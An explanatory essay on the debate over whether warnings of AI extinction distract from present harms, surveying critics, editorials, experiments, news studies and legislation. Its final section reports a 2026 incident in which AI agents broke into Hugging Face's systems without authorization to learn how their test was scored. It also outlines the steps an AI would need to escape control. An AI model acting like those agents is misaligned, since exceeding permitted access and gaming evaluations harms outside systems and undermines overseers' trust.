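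The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. On 28 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by Tegmark that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that described language models as stitching together likely words without understanding them. The researchers who wrote the paper objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted one of them, Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell), as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

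### The critics' case

DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, published a joint reply to the letter on 31 March. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named worker exploitation and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people.

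They also disliked the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which they think leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for what its builders did. This is an especially good objection to the alien comparison, because aliens would choose what they do. Someone who pictures AI as an alien may forget to ask which company trained it and on whose data. The four critics want the law to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They also want the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls" and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs.

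Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, made a similar case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies errors in face recognition, argues that AI can kill people without being superintelligent, for example when a self-driving car fails to track pedestrians. The blog post *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* quotes her conclusion that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real".

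That conclusion doesn't follow, because an uncertain danger can be worse than a certain one. This is why people insure a house against fire even when the roof already leaks. But present harms have one clear advantage as targets for policy, which is that people can check whether a remedy works. A regulator can measure how often a face-recognition system picks out the wrong person, set a limit, and measure again a year later.

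Other critics say outright that extinction is improbable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an April 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She said that focusing entirely on it takes attention from things that are really important now.

Some of the hostility is towards longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to future generations because there may be so many of them. In their reply, Gebru and her co-authors call it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. They worry because, on this view, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh most present harms. If a longtermist expects a hundred trillion future people, reducing that risk by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. However, people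 don't have to be longtermists to fear extinction, because a risk anywhere near 10% would be reason enough to worry about the eight billion people alive now.

### The *Nature* editorial

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is the best-known statement of the argument. The editorial argues that the prospect of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control AI, which helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argues that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

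In an editorial, *Nature*'s editors said they wanted the coming British summit on AI safety to include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities most at risk. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price answered this with his argument about the burden of proof. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complains that the editors dismissed the danger "pretty summarily, without engagement".

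The complaint is fair. The editors' point about competition between nations doesn't show that the danger is small, and if the danger is large, that competition makes it worse. Their point about who gets to speak is stronger because it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Even if superintelligence threatened everyone, that would be a poor reason to let the people building it write the rules.

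David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, extends the criticism to politicians. In a 2024 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues summarize, he argues that AI companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, and that political leaders do so to distract from their failure to deal with AI's present problems. He says in a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that he wants people to spend more time and money on the most pressing problems in the world today. Those problems aren't limited to AI, so his alternative to superintelligence research could be a malaria programme as easily as an audit for bias.

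### Executives who agree

Some people in the industry make a similar argument to its critics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called doomsday scenarios a distraction from immediate risks such as large-scale misinformation, according to *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*. He was about to attend the British summit that the *Nature* editors had written about.

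Gebru and Bender want strict rules for companies like Clegg's and Gomez's. Clegg and Gomez had products to sell, and a government that feared extinction might restrict the most powerful models, whatever customers used them for. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. But their position counts against the theory that talk of extinction serves the industry, because Meta should then have welcomed it. Perhaps such talk helps companies that market themselves as careful and hurts companies that don't.

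### Who has changed their mind?

Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) describes Bender as more concerned with AI's immediate risks than with any threat to humanity. Speaking to the BBC, she accuses companies of pointing to an imagined danger so that people won't notice environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). An extract from the BBC's article, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, also gives the companies' side. Technology leaders say that they are only warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority, whether now or later. Bender and her co-authors had already disputed that inevitability in 2023, when they wrote that the AI race was "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions driven by profit.

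In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard challenged the signatories of the CAIS statement, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This challenge is hard for an executive to answer, but easier for a signatory who expects the danger to come from systems several generations away. In 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. He had come to think that people working on existential risk and people working on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally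 unwilling to cooperate.

In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that works mainly on AI's current effects, is more moderate than Bender. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence gets when highly capable models already need urgent governance. Someone could accept this objection and still want a good deal of research on superintelligence.

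### How the distraction might work

Critics describe several ways in which talk of extinction could do harm, and evidence about one may reveal little about the others.

The simplest reason is that people have limited attention. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well", so that misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy seem trivial next to annihilation. Whether this amounts to distraction can depend on whether you measure the share of attention that present harms get or the total amount. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Warnings about extinction then make AI a bigger issue, and the next year it holds twenty hearings, eight of them about extinction. The share devoted to present harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, but the number has risen from ten to twelve. If the legislature only ever has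 time for ten hearings, though, each one about extinction replaces one about present harms.

Money and talent are limited too, but a grant for research on superintelligence takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. Similarly, a researcher who moves into AI safety is a loss to that work only if they would otherwise have done it. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, left mathematics for AI safety, so his move did not take a researcher away from the study of algorithmic bias.

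Executives can also set the agenda even when time and money aren't scarce. A summit might give equal time to extinction and bias but still let the heads of AI companies decide what counts as a solution to either.

Finally, talk of extinction might attract investment. As The Wire Science put it, "Doomsaying is great marketing." A technology that could end the world must be powerful, and American officials who believe this may decide that they can't let China get it first. This is plausible, but companies can also frighten customers into buying without mentioning extinction. In an interview with KQED, Hanna lists the usual warnings, such as that a manager will fall behind his competitors and a student behind her classmates.

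### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, tried to put the distraction argument into a form they could test. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, which published the letter that Gebru and her co-authors attacked. The paper lists his affiliation, and it doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, but readers should bear it in mind when the paper judges how strong the evidence is. The reconstruction runs as follows:

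1. The discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
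3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so people who reject the argument have to show that a premise is false or unsupported. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it both attracted investors and made people worry. They agree that executives are prominent in the debate, but attribute this to the money and power they already had. Tobacco and energy executives also influenced policy, by playing dangers down.

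Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies steer discussion towards the distant future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If true, this would suggest that the company was not trying to draw attention to those risks. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

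They also reject the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always fixed and that rules for current systems may also reduce later dangers. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, people who worry about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while people who worry about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent it. Overall, they find the argument's claims "largely unsupported".

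Their best objection is about causes, because critics often point to something that happened after the warnings and assume that the warnings caused it. Still, ChatGPT could explain most of the investment and the warnings could explain some of the rest. The political evidence is also thin. Newsom's veto shows that one governor resisted a bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had already spent months on it, and critics could count those months as a distraction.

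The reconstruction also makes the argument unnecessarily easy to defeat. The second premise applies only if all four effects occur, so refuting any one of them blocks the conclusion, even though a single seriously damaging effect would be enough to support a critic's case. The first premise leaves out the most familiar mechanism, competition for limited time and money. A stronger version would need to show that talk of extinction takes time, money or influence away from work on present harms, and that this work deserves them more. Researchers have since tested the first claim, while the second depends largely on how great the danger of extinction is.

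### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark answered the distraction argument two months before the *Nature* editorial, in a section of his *Don't Look Up* article headed "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems." He lists present and near-term harms, including discrimination, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and damage to mental health, and says he supports more focus on all of them. But he argues that keeping quiet about superintelligence to avoid distracting from these harms is like keeping quiet about a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change, and that the other problems will no longer matter if superintelligence kills everyone.

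He is right that a problem doesn't become unimportant because others exist. If it did, people would also have to stop campaigning against biased algorithms, since that might distract from malaria. His reply works well against anyone who literally wants people to "stop talking" about extinction, which was the demand in the *Nature* headline.

But a real asteroid would distract people from climate change, and it should. Tegmark's example shows that taking attention from other causes can be justified when the new danger is severe and well established, not that warnings about extinction leave those causes unharmed. The astronomers in his example have found the asteroid, but his critics deny that anyone has found a comparable danger from AI.

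Suppose instead that no telescope has detected an asteroid. Some astronomers have theoretical reasons to think one is coming, but others disagree, and at every climate summit the worried ones ask for half the agenda. The delegates could reasonably call this a distraction without believing that asteroids are harmless. Tegmark could reply that many AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that a warning from so many experts deserves some of the agenda, even if not half. That is a sensible answer, but it changes the question from whether to discuss the danger to how much time to give it, and the asteroid analogy doesn't help answer that.

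His reply also doesn't address the complaints about executives and hype. Those complaints have no counterpart in the asteroid analogy, because nobody sells asteroids and telescope makers don't write the rules for impacts.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreements about AI risk by using language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts, and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. If this holds more widely, many people who call extinction a distraction would stop doing so if they thought it likely.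 However, one podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and Gebru and her co-authors also object to who holds power over AI, an objection that better forecasts wouldn't settle.

### The reverse charge

The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* argues that complaints about distraction themselves distract from possible extinction. It says that current harms affect fewer people, that extinction requires more preparation, and that laws already address current harms, while few address extinction-level threats.

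Most of this assumes the threat is real, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. The point about laws is better, because extra effort often does the most good where people have done the least. But a law against discrimination does little for an applicant who can't find out that an algorithm rejected her, which is one reason Gebru and her co-authors ask for transparency.

A more careful version of the reverse charge is that work on preventing extinction does more to reduce present harms than work on present harms does to prevent extinction. A company that removes a model's biased answers may convince regulators that the model is safe, although the repair does nothing to keep a more capable model under control. A halt to development, by contrast, would also give people time to deal with job losses and misinformation. But a halt would only prevent new systems, so police forces would keep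 their existing face-recognition software, which would go on misidentifying people.

Few people publicly tell researchers who study bias to keep quiet for the sake of preventing extinction. The distraction from present harms could still be large, because a donor who thinks extinction matters most can fund only work to prevent it.

### Joining the two concerns

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the division into two camps was a mistake. Decisions about today's systems affect later ones, and some research is useful for both. Someone who works out why a model rejected a loan application, for example, may also learn how to detect deception in a more capable one.

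The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have since become misleading. In 2023, Tegmark called superintelligence a more short-term issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning. If he is right, superintelligence may arrive before some present harms end.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Asteroids and alien fleets are poor analogies for this kind of disaster, which is more like termites weakening a house for years until it falls in a storm it would once have survived. If this account is right, work on present harms is also work on existential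 risk.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) connect the two concerns in a similar way. They use Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes another catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can already be a risk factor without superintelligence. For instance, countries that believe they are in an AI arms race can become less willing to cooperate on other dangers and more willing to neglect safety.

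AI can also shift power from governments to companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service. The two sides eventually compromised, but a government that struggles to regulate a search company may find it even harder to restrain a company with a dangerous AI model.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen was unhappy that FLI's letter cited this paper. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes her complaint that important non-existential risks don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention". Her paper shows that present harms could plausibly contribute to extinction, but not how much. Almost any serious social problem makes some catastrophe a little more likely, so a government can't decide how much to spend on a problem just from knowing that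 it is a risk factor.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* questions the danger from superintelligence, but accepts that AI could kill millions if someone built it into a system for launching nuclear weapons. It suggests that a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a brilliant one. If so, testing today's systems for ordinary errors would also help to prevent mass death.

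Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would merge the two fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias and privacy belongs to it as much as work on rogue superintelligence. They argue that the name matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts. Their definition partly answers Kak's complaint, since a summit on "AI safety" would then have to invite people who study discrimination. But they also want people to judge each project on its merits, which means comparing harms that are certain with ones that may never happen, and a shared name won't make that comparison easier.

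Measures that help with both present and speculative harms avoid the problem for a while. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks—But That Doesn't Mean We Shouldn't Talk About Present Harms Too*, Brauner and Chan (2023) favour steps such as audits and stronger oversight. An auditor with access to a company's training data could check it for both racist material and instructions on making a virus. Gebru's group and FLI could both support that, as they both supported watermarks for synthetic media in 2023. They would still disagree about a six-month pause in training larger models, which would do little for workers who already filter the outputs of current models.

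## Does the evidence show that it distracts?

Talk of extinction might make ordinary people worry less about present harms. It might also push those harms out of the news, or off the agendas of governments and donors. Large experiments on ordinary people have found little sign of distraction. The evidence on news coverage and institutions is thinner, and some of it supports the critics' claim of distraction.

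### Experiments with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that no group got livelier writing than another.

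Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated present harms lower.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Clear result? |
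|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
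| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for the number of tests. In the table, a result is described as clear only if it remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

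The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable of causing them. Perhaps a person who reads that AI could end the world finds it easier to believe that AI could also put people out of work.

The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only result that looks like distraction. People who had read about extinction expected present harms to matter somewhat less, as you might expect if bias seems minor next to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the drop didn't reappear. Their figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely among the people in the third experiment. The comparison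 isn't perfect, because half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas people in the third rated all of them.

In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. But they expected the two to have about the same impact, which is strange if the catastrophe is human extinction. Either many of them weren't picturing the death of everyone, or the scale, which stopped at 10, was too short to show how much worse that would be.

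### What the experiments leave out

Participants read five headlines once, which may be too little to change how they rank AI's dangers. Critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. The experiments also didn't test Tegmark's asteroid or Hinton's alien analogies, which might stay in people's minds longer than an ordinary headline.

The way Hoes and Gilardi measured concern is a bigger problem. Someone who is distracted from an issue doesn't think about it, but participants had to think about present harms to rate them. Suppose a woman reads about extinction every morning and never thinks about biased hiring software. If a researcher asks her about it, she may sincerely answer that it is a serious problem, then forget it again. An open question such as "What should the government do about AI?" would be a better test of what is on her mind. Another would be asking people to divide an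 imaginary budget between the two kinds of risk.

The ratings also don't measure what people do. The first experiment included a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. A person can remain just as concerned about bias and still spend her only free evening campaigning against superintelligence.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the result more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes much further, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make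 the public indifferent to present harms, but they didn't test decisions about news coverage, summit agendas or grants.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues called the distraction argument largely unsupported, relying partly on an analysis that Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and places himself closer to the people who worry about extinction. Within about two months that spring, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the CAIS statement had all put extinction in the news. Grunewald looked at what happened afterwards, reasoning that if this had taken attention from present harms, there should be signs of it.

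Google searches showed few signs of distraction. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, as did searches for several organizations that study present harms, though searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, which could hide a distraction effect, so Grunewald tried to remove its influence statistically. He then estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowered searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organization, by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing else, such as a news story about both subjects, affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald admits that this is unrealistic.

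People who work on present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump. Journalists who report a warning about extinction often call a critic for a reply, which may help explain these gains. But the gains are weak evidence of attention to the harms themselves, because someone may follow Bender for her attacks on doomsday talk and learn little about wrongful arrests.

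Grants are more concrete evidence. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. Ford also gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

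These grants are evidence against the fear that donors would abandon the field at once. They can't show whether the field would have received more without the talk of extinction, and foundations may take a year or more to respond to a change in public debate. Grunewald would also have needed comparable totals for existential risk research to show whether the balance between the two kinds of work shifted.

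Grunewald also considered environmental campaigns, where a similar dispute might have arisen over whether concern about climate change distracts from the air pollution that is already killing people. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and much of it comes from the same emissions that warm the climate. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over the past three decades, most clearly in richer countries. It might have fallen faster if people had worried less about the climate, but nobody can observe that, and Grunewald leaves the question open.

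### What newspapers covered

Outside experiments, the public learns about many harms only if journalists report them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzes 16,312 English-language articles that described at least one negative effect of AI. The articles came from news outlets in 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the wave of warnings in 2023. One article could count under several headings.

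| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 7% of the articles mentioned an existential risk, while discrimination alone appeared in 13%, so talk of extinction does not seem to have taken over the news. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

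The critics can still point to the last row. Nearly four times as many articles mentioned existential risk as mentioned environmental damage, even though data centres already use a great deal of electricity and water. But this doesn't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of the environment, because journalists might have ignored the water use of data centres anyway.

The counts have other limits. Allaham and colleagues had a language model sort the articles. On 1,060 examples that they also sorted themselves, the model put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. An article also counted the same whether extinction was its main subject or came up in one sentence. Most importantly, the percentages combine almost three years of articles, so they can't show whether coverage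 of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

The same researchers examined 12,385 articles from six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Socioeconomic and environmental harms got the most coverage in the United States, at 37.3% of articles, while malicious use got the most in Britain and Australia. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20% of the American articles, but it includes ordinary failures, so that figure would greatly overstate the share of news about extinction. In this category, left-leaning outlets reported that a chatbot's safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind.

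*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a later study of three leading American dailies, also finds that they emphasize everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. It finds a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discuss their own products. This gives some support to the complaint that industry voices have too much influence, but here they make AI sound better rather than more dangerous.

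News stories about AI's present harms can be as sensational as stories about extinction. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* examines 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about people whose mental health crises involved chatbots. The researchers rated 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist, the most common rating. Because they searched for articles on this subject, the sample can't be used to estimate its share of the news, but editors were willing to run frightening stories about harm to living people.

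Fear of losing control of AI also predates the letters of 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about loss of control along with hopes for better healthcare. It adds that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly scarce. The articles in these studies were published before Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, and coverage may have changed since then.

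### Who sets the agenda?

A minister might come home from a summit on extinction risk just as worried about biased software as before, but still spend the next year arranging tests for the largest models. Researchers could detect this distraction from her diary but not from a survey of her opinions.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that something like this has happened. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative dangers governments discuss. Their main examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed common rules for AI.

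Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 academic papers to show what governments were overlooking, and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories. Many papers dealt with bias and discrimination, while others covered subjects such as unreliable answers and propaganda. The review is good evidence that researchers had described a wide range of harms by the time the summit met. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues didn't analyse what delegates said or what governments did afterwards as systematically. They also reviewed only academic research, so their findings don't show how much attention regulators were already giving these harms.

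The summit's programme supports them to some extent. According to Grunewald, three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organizers explained that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but otherwise present harms have lost a place on the most prominent agenda without getting more attention elsewhere.

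It also matters who gets to define a problem. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers racial bias in its software for screening job applicants. Lawmakers and campaigners may worry about the applicants' rights, while the company worries about its reputation.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks, but added that it couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The committee hadn't forgotten about present harms, though it may have issued the warning because it saw ministers being distracted.

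The US government's main effort that autumn was broader than the summit. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald considered the summit weaker evidence than the order, because it makes sense for an international meeting to concentrate on dangers that would affect the whole world. President Trump has since rescinded the order. Because it covered both kinds of danger, its removal shows that people can lose protection from present harms for reasons other than fear of extinction.

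*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that shared visions of AI's future influence what institutions fund and regulate. It distinguishes three groups with different visions: people who warn of extinction, scholars who study present harms, and accelerationists, who think regulation threatens innovation and national advantage. A politician who agrees with the accelerationists might reject a rule against biased software without considering extinction at all. Anyone who blames talk of extinction for a missing law would therefore first need to check whether accelerationists stopped it.

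Critics have continued to make the charge since Hoes and Gilardi published their results. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, who studies the power of technology companies, for the view that stories of a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments address only the claim about the public, because they didn't study regulators.

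In their September 2026 survey of research, Freire and colleagues say the experiments weigh against a simple theory of distraction among individuals but leave open whether discussion of existential risk affects institutional agendas, funding, the choice of experts and the attention of regulators. That is a fair reading. Researchers could test for distraction in institutions by counting the hours that legislative committees spend on each subject before and after a major warning, or by asking donors what they would have funded instead.

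### California and the European Union

If fear of extinction dominated lawmaking, laws on catastrophic risk should pass while laws on present harms stall. California showed some signs of this in the autumn of 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, then vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers.

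In September 2026, however, California passed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, along with measures on auditing AI. Warnings about extinction had become far more prominent over the previous year, yet lawmakers still protected workers from a present harm. The auditing measures could address either present harms or the risk of extinction, depending on what auditors have to look for.

One state's laws can't show how much more the state would have done without the warnings. Workers and their unions also have a direct interest in limiting automated firing, so efforts to limit it had organized support that efforts against other harms lack. People don't know in advance whether a face-recognition system will misidentify them, which makes it much harder for those at risk to organize.

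The European Union at first looks like a better example for the critics. It postponed its AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing, the uses that worry people who study discrimination. Meanwhile, in August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the systems that people fear might lead to superintelligence.

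The Commission gave a different reason when it proposed postponing the duties in November 2025. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and it presented the change as part of an effort to simplify digital rules and reduce costs for business. Officials don't always state all their reasons, but these suggest that the delay came from slow preparation and economic pressure rather than a decision that extinction mattered more. Accelerationists are therefore a more likely influence on the delay than people who warn about superintelligence.

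The rules on general-purpose models also address present complaints by requiring companies to publish a summary of their training data and to have a policy on copyright. Gebru and her co-authors asked for disclosure of training data in their reply to the pause letter. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce larger risks, so the same rules serve people on both sides of the dispute.

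### When AI agents broke into real systems

*Humanity in the Age of AI* divides AI's dangers into observable "Level 1" risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, and speculative "Level 2" risks, such as a misaligned superintelligence. The hacking incidents of 2026 are hard to place in either group. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did observable harm, but its cause was a kind of misalignment. To find out how their test was scored, the agents broke into another company's systems without authorization.

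Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen linked present harms to extinction indirectly, by arguing that AI could worsen other dangers such as war. The link is more direct when an engineer prevents test agents from reaching outside systems, because she protects companies now and also learns something about how to contain more capable AI later. It makes little sense to accuse her of neglecting present harms in favor of speculative ones.

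The incidents could still draw attention away from other victims. A legislature that spends a session on rogue agents may have no time left for tenants whom an algorithm has turned down. But both are present harms, so calling the first one science fiction would not settle which should get the time. Lawmakers would have to compare how many people each problem hurts, how badly, and what a law could do about it.

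The attack also doesn't show that extinction is likely. To wipe out humanity, AI would have to pursue goals that people didn't intend, get past the limits on its behaviour, stay out of control once people tried to stop it, and have some way to kill everyone. The attack is evidence that AI systems can do the first two. It is much weaker evidence for the other two, since people discovered what the agents had done and investigated it, and agents that can break into a company's computers may be far from able to kill everyone.

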